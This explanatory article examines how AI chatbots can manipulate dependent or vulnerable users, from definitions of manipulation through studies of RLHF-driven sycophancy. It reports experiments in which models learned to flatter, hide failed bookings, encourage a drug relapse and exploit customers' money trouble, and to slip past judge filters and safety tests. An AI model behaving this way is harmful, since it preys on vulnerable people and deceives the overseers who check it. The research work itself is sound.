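# Manipulation risks of AI systems for dependent and vulnerable users

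## What manipulation, vulnerability and reliance mean

People ask chatbots about medicines, debts, marriages and wills, and some talk to one every day because they have few people to talk to. A chatbot is a product built on a large language model (a model, for short), a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces replies in ordinary language. Dementia, illness, distress or isolation can leave a person less able to check those replies. Whether a chatbot can manipulate such a person depends both on facts about machines and people and on what "manipulate" means, which philosophers have disputed since the 1970s.

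A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), it picks up the patterns in that writing, including the manipulative behaviour found in novels. Its developers then collect people's ratings of its replies and train it to give the kind of reply that people rate highly.

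### Manipulation and its relatives

Suppose an 80-year-old widower asks a chatbot whether to change his will. The will leaves his house to his two children equally, but he is thinking of leaving all of it to his daughter, who lives nearby and drives him to the hospital.

A reply might set out what the daughter has given up to help him, how his son may take the news and how likely a court challenge is, and then recommend seeing a lawyer. This is rational persuasion, which means influencing someone with relevant facts and arguments that they are free to weigh and reject. It is still rational persuasion if the reply ends by favouring one child. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), rational persuasion works only if the evidence holds up to the person's own scrutiny.

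Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning rather than giving them reasons. Suppose a man is deciding who should have his house. At midnight he tells an AI system that he feels like a burden, and it replies that a father who really loved his daughter would not keep her waiting. The reply is manipulative because it puts pressure on him without giving him any reason why she should have the house.

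Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, for instance that a son who lives abroad cannot inherit. Most writers treat it as one common means of manipulation. True statements can also deceive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. True stories about sons who squandered their inheritance could mislead the widower in the same way.

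Coercion takes away a person's options without interfering with their reasoning. If software that controlled the man's pension withheld the payments until he signed, he would have a good reason to sign and would know exactly what was happening.

Nudging changes how a choice is presented without removing any option, as when an online will form has "leave everything as it is" already ticked. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that nutrition labels are not, because they help people reflect, but suspect that placing salad at eye level in a cafeteria is, because it works best on people who do not notice. Defenders of nudging reply that every form and cafeteria must have some layout, so choosing one on purpose does no extra wrong. Robert Noggle responds in *The Ethics of Manipulation*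 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other but still may not deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the closing doors. This seems to answer the general defence, but it leaves open whether pre-ticking a box is comparably wrong.

The definition of manipulation is also unclear at the boundaries. People accept most of what others tell them without weighing it, and a photograph of a diseased lung moves smokers without teaching them anything new, yet few would call either one manipulation. If manipulation had to bypass reason altogether, guilt trips would not count, because the target is still thinking. The word "weakening" lets the definition cover guilt trips, but it leaves some cases hard to classify.

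### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Suppose the midnight message works, and the new will is the one a careful lawyer would have recommended. Susser and colleagues hold that the man is still harmed, because the harm lies in how he came to decide. He acted for a reason he could not recognise as his own, and he may not understand later why he did it. They accept that a benefit such as saving a life might outweigh this harm, but they expect such cases to be rare.

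Akbulut and colleagues call this "process harm" and distinguish it from "outcome harm", which also requires the person's beliefs or behaviour to change in a way that goes against their interests. Depending on which harm they are studying, researchers measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, or efficacy, which is how often those tactics change people's beliefs or actions. Google DeepMind's experiments measure the two separately, while legal definitions such as the one in the EU's AI Act focus more on outcomes.

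Not everyone accepts that the process harm is always present. Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically. The philosopher Sarah Buss makes a related point, that manipulation usually leaves the choice to the target, as when the widower picks up the pen himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that false beliefs and pressure make people worse at reaching ends they chose freely, which is a loss of autonomy in one reasonable sense.

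How much this matters probably depends on the person. Someone with a sound memory and a week to think may dismiss the message, and it is then hard to see how it affected their reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues count even a failed attempt as a harm, which seems too strong in that case. The attempt is still evidence about the model, and it gives the developer reason to act before the same message reaches someone less able to dismiss it.

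### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

In a version of this case without malice, the widower describes his plan and the chatbot calls it wise and generous. It would have praised the opposite plan too, because the people who rated replies during training gave higher marks to praise. Nobody at the company wanted him flattered, and nobody there gains from the will. Researchers call this pattern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Does it count as manipulation if nobody intended it?

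Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. "Covertly" means that the person is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it by trying. The flattery comes close to meeting that condition. The man can see the praise, but to learn that he would have received it whatever he wrote, he would have to open a fresh conversation, describe the reverse plan and compare the answers. The case still falls outside the definition because the influence is not intentional, unless a company's general wish to please its customers counts as intention.

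Hiddenness may be the wrong test for manipulation. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his grown daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. He does all of this openly. Susser and colleagues would say that he failed to hide his strategy and so did not, strictly speaking, manipulate her, even though she canceled. Klenk adds that if influence must be hidden to be manipulative, a target can end the manipulation by noticing it, which makes prevention the target's responsibility. Someone with dementia may be unable to take on that responsibility.

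Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of certain standards. Beliefs ought to be true, emotions ought to suit the situation, and attention ought to go to what matters most for the choice. This account fits lies and misplaced guilt well but not nagging, because a parent who is nagged into buying a phone need not believe anything false. By 2020 Noggle had therefore widened the account to cover mistakes in general, and Noggle's 2025 book on manipulation counts giving in against one's own better judgment as one of them.

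The flattered widower ends up in a faulty state, since he is surer of his plan than his reasons warrant. But on Noggle's view, as Werner (2024) describes it in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, a manipulative act also needs an agent who influences the other person intentionally. Philosophers who share this view disagree about whether the influencer must regard the induced state as faulty or whether it need only be faulty in fact. The factual standard is easier to apply to a chatbot, because there is no settled way to find out what, if anything, a model regards as faulty.

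Klenk's own account defines manipulation by a disregard for reasons rather than by a bad intention. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) allows "aims" to mean function, so that the account can cover software. A video site's "watch next" suggestion has the function of keeping people watching, whether or not it shows them reasons to watch. The flattery fits this account closely, because the model flatters the man as a result of flattery having raised ratings, regardless of whether it tells him anything about his will. Klenk thought at the time that products like ChatGPT pursued no goal beyond predicting text, and saw the danger in future systems tuned for influence. That view was already out of date,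 because training on ratings also gives a model's replies the function of winning approval.

The indifference view may count too much as manipulation. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they win elections still counts as manipulative. By the same reasoning, accurate advice about the will would be manipulative if the model produced it only because raters liked accuracy. Klenk lists overbreadth among the open problems and suggests comparing the method used with the one that would have been used if the purpose were to reveal reasons. With that purpose, the model would give much the same advice about the will, but a very different reply in place of the flattery. The comparison sorts the cases sensibly, but it then draws a distinction that indifference was supposed to draw.

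Carroll and colleagues do not offer a single definition. They describe AI manipulation along four axes, which they call incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Formally, there has to be a causal path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person's state. Here the path runs from praise to a pleased rater to a higher score. The pleased person on that path is the rater, though; the widower meets a habit that the model formed on other people.
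- **Intent.** This means less than it does for humans, and Carroll and colleagues say that it implies nothing about minds and excuses no designer. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Adaptation would be one sign. If the man writes that he distrusts compliments and the chatbot simply goes on praising him, that looks like habit; if its replies shift to a subtler way of pleasing him, planning becomes a better explanation.
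- **Covertness.** This is a matter of degree: how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change him. It is fairly high for praise that would have come regardless.
- **Harm.** The usual test is whether the person would have been better off without the influence, and it needs a baseline. The widower without this chatbot might have had a blunter chatbot, a talkative neighbour or nobody, and each comparison could give a different answer.

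The flattering chatbot therefore has a clear incentive to manipulate, but its intent is doubtful, its behaviour is fairly covert, and the harm is unknown. This assessment doesn't give a yes-or-no answer, but researchers can use it to decide what to investigate. Carroll and colleagues are also wary of leaving intent out entirely, because a system trying out behaviour at random might then count as manipulative by accident. Rewarded flattery isn't accidental in that sense, because the system keeps repeating it.

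One could also hold that manipulation requires intention and that machines therefore don't manipulate, or that they do so only in a looser sense. Human cases suggest that the intention requirement is not very strict. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives neglectful relatives extravagant gifts and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. Many people would still call that manipulative. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, thinks it is enough that someone aims to get their way and is reckless about how they do it. For software, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes relying on the intentions of the designers or the user, or on the product's purpose, or else asking which effects were foreseeable, as negligence law does.

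Much of this dispute is about blame. The widower's unearned confidence is the same whether a swindler or a training process produced it, and a definition based on how the influence works can cover both. Intention matters more for deciding who is responsible, and foreseeability looks like the most usable standard for judging the responsibility of a company that knows its raters reward praise.

### Vulnerability

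A vulnerable user is one whose condition or situation makes manipulation more likely to succeed or its harm greater. Either can occur without the other. A failing memory makes a person easier to mislead, while someone whose only asset is a house has more to lose from one bad decision about it, even if their memory is perfect. Mistakes in a will are especially hard to correct, because the family may find them only after the one person who could correct them has died.

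Vulnerability can be lasting, as with dementia or long isolation, or temporary, as in the weeks after a funeral, during a fever or after a sleepless night. Advertisers may be able to target people at the times when they are most vulnerable. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, according to which the company could tell from teenagers' activity when they felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said that it had never used this to target advertisements, but did not deny having the ability. Susser and colleagues also imagine a psychiatrist's advertisement that appears only to people who seem depressed, and only at the hours when they are likely to feel worst.

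Lasting and temporary vulnerability often combine. In a case that Klenk takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, an office rival openly and repeatedly offers drinks to a recovering alcoholic, who refuses them until one particularly stressful day. Manipulation can also deepen the weakness it exploits. A person who has learned to doubt his own judgment is easier to manipulate again, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about gaslighting.

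Vulnerability also depends on the kind of influence. Poor understanding exposes people mainly to trickery, while financial or emotional desperation exposes them mainly to pressure. A lonely retired accountant might catch every false figure in a chatbot's reply but still find it unbearable to displease the chatbot.

Age alone is a poor measure of vulnerability. Older people have higher rates of dementia and bereavement, which can make them easier to manipulate, but many people of eighty are affected by neither. Some people develop dementia before sixty-five, and a man of forty in the week after his divorce may be easier to manipulate than his father. A rule based on age would therefore restrict many people who need no protection and miss many who do. It also risks insulting older people by attributing choices that others dislike to manipulation. The writer Sarah Skwire accused two economists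 of doing this to poorer people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a general caution from her complaint. An old man who disinherits his son may have been manipulated, or he may have good reasons that he does not want to share.

### Reliance and trust

Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will work or be right. People rely on lifts, bus timetables and strangers' driving. Reliance becomes dependence when a person cannot easily give the thing up, for practical or emotional reasons.

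The philosopher Annette Baier argued in her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust" that trust is more than reliance. Someone who trusts relies on another person's good will, and accepts being exposed to that person's ill will or indifference without expecting it. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had overslept one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits rather than his good will.

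People check a chatbot differently depending on whether they rely on it or trust it. If the widower merely relies on it, he has reason to watch its record, and one wrong answer about inheritance tax should make him more careful. If he trusts it, he may stop watching because he believes it has good will towards him. Praise and warm replies encourage that belief, which on Baier's account is mistaken unless the chatbot has good will, and nobody has established that it does. Even if it has none, he may feel betrayed when its advice turns out badly. The company, at least, could betray him in Baier's full sense, because its staff can know how people use the product and can care, or fail to care, what happens to them.

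## How training on user approval can teach a model to exploit a few people

The chatbot that praised the widower's plan had learned to do so from paid raters, who knew nothing about him. Developers can also train a model on its own users' reactions, such as clicks on the thumbs-up button under a reply. These reactions cost a company nothing and show what keeps customers satisfied. But the model's reward would then depend on the widower's own reactions, and a chatbot that keeps notes on earlier conversations may have a lot of information about him.

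### From a thumbs-up to flattery

Training on user approval is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which each reply's score, called the reward, makes the model more or less likely to write similar replies. The reward doesn't record why a reply scored well, so a thumbs-up from someone who only feels helped can count the same as one from someone who was helped. Because a model's replies vary partly at random, a few will flatter, leave out bad news or promise too much, and if those score higher than the rest, each round of training makes them more common.

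Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens in the case of a user who holds a false belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealised version of the training, the probability of a reply y to a message x changes from π₀(y|x) to

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, β is the strength of the training, and Z keeps the probabilities adding up to one. If a share a of the replies agreed with the false belief before training, that share changes by

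a · (1 − a) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) among the agreeing replies and m₀ is the average among the others. Sycophancy grows whenever m₁ is larger. Because the exponential gives extra weight to extreme scores, a handful of very popular flattering replies can be enough, even if honest corrections score better on average. The factor a · (1 − a) is close to zero when the model almost never agreed with the false belief to begin with, so a model that is sure of its facts changes little.

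Training on user approval amplifies a preference already present in the scores. Shapira and colleagues trace this preference to raters who favour replies that agree with them. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its earlier level. That might work for flattery, but it would do nothing about replies that win approval by hiding bad news.

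### The 2024 experiment

The formula describes one message at a time. In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed for the first time, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training can also teach a model to sort people and manipulate only those who reward it.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. No real users took part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and another model rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the imagined user would. The researchers counted conversations in the top sixteenth as a thumbs-up and those in the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained Llama on both groups, had it hold new conversations and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped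 rising.

At first every simulated user was "gameable", which means that harmful replies could win their approval. The researchers built four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** Users described a temptation, such as drinking or theft, and wanted encouragement. The model learned to give it. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medicine from the pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep the stock records from giving it away.
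- **Booking.** Users asked for a flight, a table or a ticket, but the booking software always failed, and they could not see the failure. Admitting the error brought bad ratings. The model learned to report a successful booking, to go on asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Action advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more of them went ahead.
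- **Politics.** The model already tended to agree with users, and ended up endorsing even the most extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on.

### Two users in a hundred

Not everyone who talks to a therapist wants encouragement to steal, so the researchers divided the therapy users into a gameable group, who rewarded validation, and a second group, who rewarded sound advice. For the gameable group, they told Claude to write character traits implying that the patient was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot therapist and easy for it to convince. The other patients had traits implying that they were independent and made their own decisions. The model read these traits along with each message, in a note presented as the chatbot's memory of the user.

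Even when only 2% of the patients were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still treating the other 98% properly. In another example, Pedro, an exhausted restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, asks a model trained with 10% gameable patients whether a small dose would get him through the week. The model told him to take it when the note described him as dependent on the therapist's guidance, but answered the same message with a warning about relapse when the note described him as willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family.

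Why would training favour this split? Some simple arithmetic helps, though the numbers here are only an illustration and do not come from the experiment. Let p be the share of susceptible users, g the reward gained by manipulating one of them, and l the reward lost by trying it on anyone else. Compared with treating everybody properly, exploiting everybody changes the average reward per conversation by

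p·g − (1 − p)·l

Now let the model exploit only people who show a certain cue. The cue correctly picks out a share t of the susceptible users and wrongly picks out a share f of the others, so the change becomes

p·t·g − (1 − p)·f·l

With p = 0.02, t = 0.9, f = 0.01 and g = l = 1, the first sum is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 and the second is 0.018 − 0.0098 = +0.0082. Training would heavily penalize indiscriminate manipulation and slightly reward targeted manipulation. Neither sum includes the harm to the people targeted.

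Targeting only works if the cue is accurate. With the same numbers, targeting no longer increases the model's reward once the cue wrongly picks out about 1.8% of ordinary users. If the cue never picks out the wrong person, targeting increases reward however rare susceptible users are. This fits the researchers' finding, in a blog post of the same title, that the amount of harm to gameable users hardly changed with their share of the population. They argue that learning depends on the absolute number of examples. For example, a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, even a very small percentage provides many examples.

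Williams and colleagues worried that the word "gullible" was too obvious a cue, so they also tried others, in tests where half of the users were gameable. In one version, the two groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the cue was gullibility. In another version, the opening messages were identical, and the model could tell the groups apart only from the conversation that followed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, but also in 20% of conversations with the other users.

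Sorting that crude increases reward when half of the users are susceptible, but with the illustrative rewards above, it would reduce reward by about 0.18 per conversation if only 2% were. The 2% result therefore depends on a clear cue about who is susceptible. The researchers supplied one in the memory note, partly to represent what a model could learn over very long conversations. Someone who consults a chatbot every day about their health, family and money may be giving it such a cue without knowing it.

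### Why the remedies and the tests fell short

Mixing examples of good behaviour into the training reduced the harm slightly in some settings and hardly at all in others. The researchers tried two public safety datasets, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data in some runs.

The researchers had more success using a second model as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They gave the judge a general instruction, a set of written principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in some runs they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. No version was clearly best, and the filter failed in two ways.

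In therapy and politics, the judge filtered out most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned the harmful behaviour anyway. Among the replies that passed, the slightly more indulgent ones still scored higher, and the model extrapolated from them. By the end, the judge was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. If this happens generally, removing harmful examples from training data is not enough. Developers would also have to ensure that slightly worse replies don't consistently outscore slightly better ones, which is much harder to check.

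In the booking setting, the judge missed the harm even though the researchers had told it that users could not see errors and that hiding them was deception. The filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all. It told one user who wanted tickets for an international film festival that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. A user with a false confirmation finds out at the cinema, but one who is persuaded to stay at home may never learn that the booking had failed. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole because the incentive to manipulate remains after each detected form of manipulation disappears.

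Standard safety tests barely detected any of this. The researchers ran two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. One of the sycophancy tests asks quiz questions, adds a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and measures how much accuracy drops. Such tests include no dependent patients, so the cue that triggers the harmful behaviour is missing. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved models' test scores but left most of the harm in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on the scores would have been misled.

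A reader of the blog post suggested running the tests with each user's memory note included. The researchers replied that this would be affordable and would probably catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour.

Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When the researchers asked the model to write private notes before each reply, it nearly always justified the harmful advice in them as good for the user. Its notes on Pedro also included the aim to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". This resembles the planning that Carroll and colleagues treat as a sign of intent, but it is weak evidence because the researchers had instructed the model very forcefully to state its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

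### Would real people reward this?

No human gave any of the feedback in the experiment, and some of it was implausible. Real booking software does not fail every time, and risky habits do not reliably make people happier with their chatbot. Williams and colleagues concede both points but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They argue that, given the 2% result, only a few real users would have to give such feedback. They think some will, because people like to hear that they are right, rate a reply before its consequences arrive and cannot see everything the software did. An experiment with real users would have been expensive and ethically difficult. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human evaluators' approval taught models to pass off wrong answers as right ones.

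These replies seem sufficient to support the claim that training on user approval can teach a model to exploit a few people. They don't show how many real people would reward harmful advice, or whether the cue that marks those people would be clear enough for a model to recognize.

Meta has since trained a model on the approval of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a million replies from the Meta AI chatbot and trained a program to predict which ones users would mark with a heart. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared the resulting models with live users. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also dropped. A version with less weight on hearts received about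 10% more, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and the most heavily trained version of the model also began saying "bye" when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every turn. This shows that approval from real users can reward something other than good advice. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where lonely or distressed people might well be overrepresented. But Han and colleagues did not report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, so their result does not confirm that models trained this way target them.

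### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

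The checks before release failed. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the version OpenAI chose had stood out in trials partly because users were more likely to return to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI later restored a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged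 was also sycophantic. The company kept that version to preserve improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

This episode partly answers the objection about simulated users, since real ratings helped to push a widely used product towards flattery. The model did not target particular users, though. Many people enjoy praise, so p in the arithmetic above was large and flattery could win approval without targeting. Because the flattery was widespread, it also reached people who disliked it, and their complaints are probably why the problem was discovered within days. If an update had flattered only a small group of dependent users, they might have been pleased, and the averages in the company's trials would hardly have changed.

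### Larger and newer models

Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was small even in 2024. Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion. They expected the result to hold for other training methods too, because the harm comes from the feedback.

Later work complicates that expectation. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted all but the booking setting from the original four and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. Larger models exploited these users less in therapy talk (the correlation between size and harm was −0.84) but more in action advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72).

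To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the action-advice setting step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to break the link between model size and harm. The pattern resembled that of therapy talk only after they had also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning, but they are also better at detecting from a user's tone that the user wants approval. This is a concern for people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot, where the model gets no explicit warning that a user is vulnerable.

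The training method also mattered. Eshuijs and colleagues trained their models by comparing five replies to the same message, so a harmful reply that a model almost never wrote had little chance of being reinforced. The 2024 method picked the best-rated conversations from a large pool, so it could select even a rare harmful reply. Safety training can therefore offer some protection, depending on the method. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without such training became roughly as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chatbots. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether any of this holds for the largest commercial models.

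There is evidence from much newer models, but it concerns instructions rather than training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and a hidden objective, such as getting the customer to accept a voucher. The customers were again simulated. One had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher, and said money was extremely tight. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials without the hidden objective, but when given the objective, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

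Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden objective, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do so. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in about 2% of replies at most, so a capable model doesn't have to behave this way. Among the nine openly available models, mentioning distress raised the rate of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points compared with saying they were calm, and mentioning money trouble raised it by 10.4 points. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and customers who admitted to knowing little were exploited slightly less than those who claimed some knowledge.

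Most of these models can already turn a disclosed weakness into a sales argument when an instruction gives them a goal, and training on approval could give them a goal without any instruction. Jiang and colleagues also trained programs to recognise exploitative replies from the text alone. The programs were right 79% of the time, while general-purpose models acting as judges averaged at most 62%. The programs did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training examples, and the four kinds in the study did not include illness or memory loss.

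## How far AI can change beliefs and choices

The models pushed simulated customers towards a voucher, and these customers had no money to lose and no beliefs to change. To test whether such replies work on people, researchers have to give a model a goal, let people talk to it and measure what those people think and do afterwards. Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm, so they use small sums, invented products and mostly healthy adults.

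### Google DeepMind's experiment

In Google DeepMind's March 2026 study, Akbulut and colleagues tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people from crowd-work platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each person took part in a session on public policy, finance or health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy sessions, they rated a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In the finance sessions, they divided a hypothetical sum between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky, and in the health sessions, they chose between two fictional food supplements.

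About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving them to one side. In half of the chats, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the other half, they suggested no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and made two choices. One was whether to take a free action, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. The other was whether to donate some or all of a small bonus to a campaign group, invest it or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The bonus was at most $3 in the American policy sessions. The campaign group and the investment were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

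Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, among people who at first preferred the other fund, 327 switched to the one that the manipulative model promoted and 175 did not. Among card readers, 153 switched and 282 did not. The odds ratio is

(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) = 3.44

People were a little less than twice as likely to switch with the chatbot (65%) as with the cards (35%). The ratio of 3.44 compares the odds of switching, so it is larger than the ratio of the two percentages. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards.

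Each cell in the table shows the number for the model told to manipulate, followed by the number for the model with only a covert goal. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes 1. "Strengthened" means someone who was neutral or already leaned the model's way moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale.

| Outcome, compared with cards | Public policy | Finance | Health |
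|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Switched sides | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Took the free action | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Put money at stake | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini changed opinions more reliably than it changed behaviour. It clearly affected what people did with their money only in finance, where 62% of people who talked to the manipulative model invested some of their bonus, compared with 52% of people who read cards.

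On one health measure, however, the cards did better than the model. The model with only a covert goal strengthened the preference of 50% of the people who were neutral or already agreed with it, compared with 58% for the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health may have made it stick closely to the information supplied. Participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

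How effective the AI appears seems to depend heavily on the cards it is compared with. In the raw counts, the manipulative model strengthened the views of 59% of people in health and 49% in finance, while the finance cards did so for only 17%. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, called the AI least effective on health. That was true relative to the cards, but it would be risky to conclude that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

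The study also had no group that talked to an honest chatbot. Some of the effect may come from good arguments, or from a conversation holding people's attention better than a card does, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, Indian participants were less likely to change their views in the direction they already leaned, but more likely to sign up, donate or buy. The comparisons pool the chatbot groups with the card readers, and the policies and payments differed by country, so the results do not show that Indians are more or less susceptible to AI. They are still a good reason not to generalise from one country to another.

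### More tactics, similar results

A second model checked Gemini's replies in the policy sessions for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a covert goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on another group of people were the most common. The second model was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones, so the rates are approximate.

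Using manipulative tactics more than three times as often made little difference to the outcome. On policy, the two versions of Gemini did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were somewhat less likely to change a person's belief, while attacking other groups and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more change. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. These are correlations, and Gemini could have turned to guilt because someone was already resisting.

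In another experiment, reported by DeepLearning.AI in *Measuring Models' Manipulation*, Jocelyn Shen and colleagues at MIT and Carnegie Mellon had more than 1,000 people ask GPT-4o for personal advice. The researchers instructed some versions of the model to serve interests other than the user's. The scores from programs that detect manipulative language had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. General-purpose models that read the conversations and estimated the change did better, with correlations of about 0.36 to 0.44.

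A developer therefore cannot measure harm to users by counting manipulative phrases. A low count can also mislead, because a model that rarely uses obvious tactics may still influence people's beliefs or choices.

### Advice with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that includes the missing comparison with an honest chatbot. Each of the 233 adults in it made three imaginary decisions, either about purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine, a clothes shop) or about emotional problems (low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend, criticism at work). Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that did not exist or one with a costly subscription, and a harmful response to a quarrel might be withdrawing or blaming oneself.

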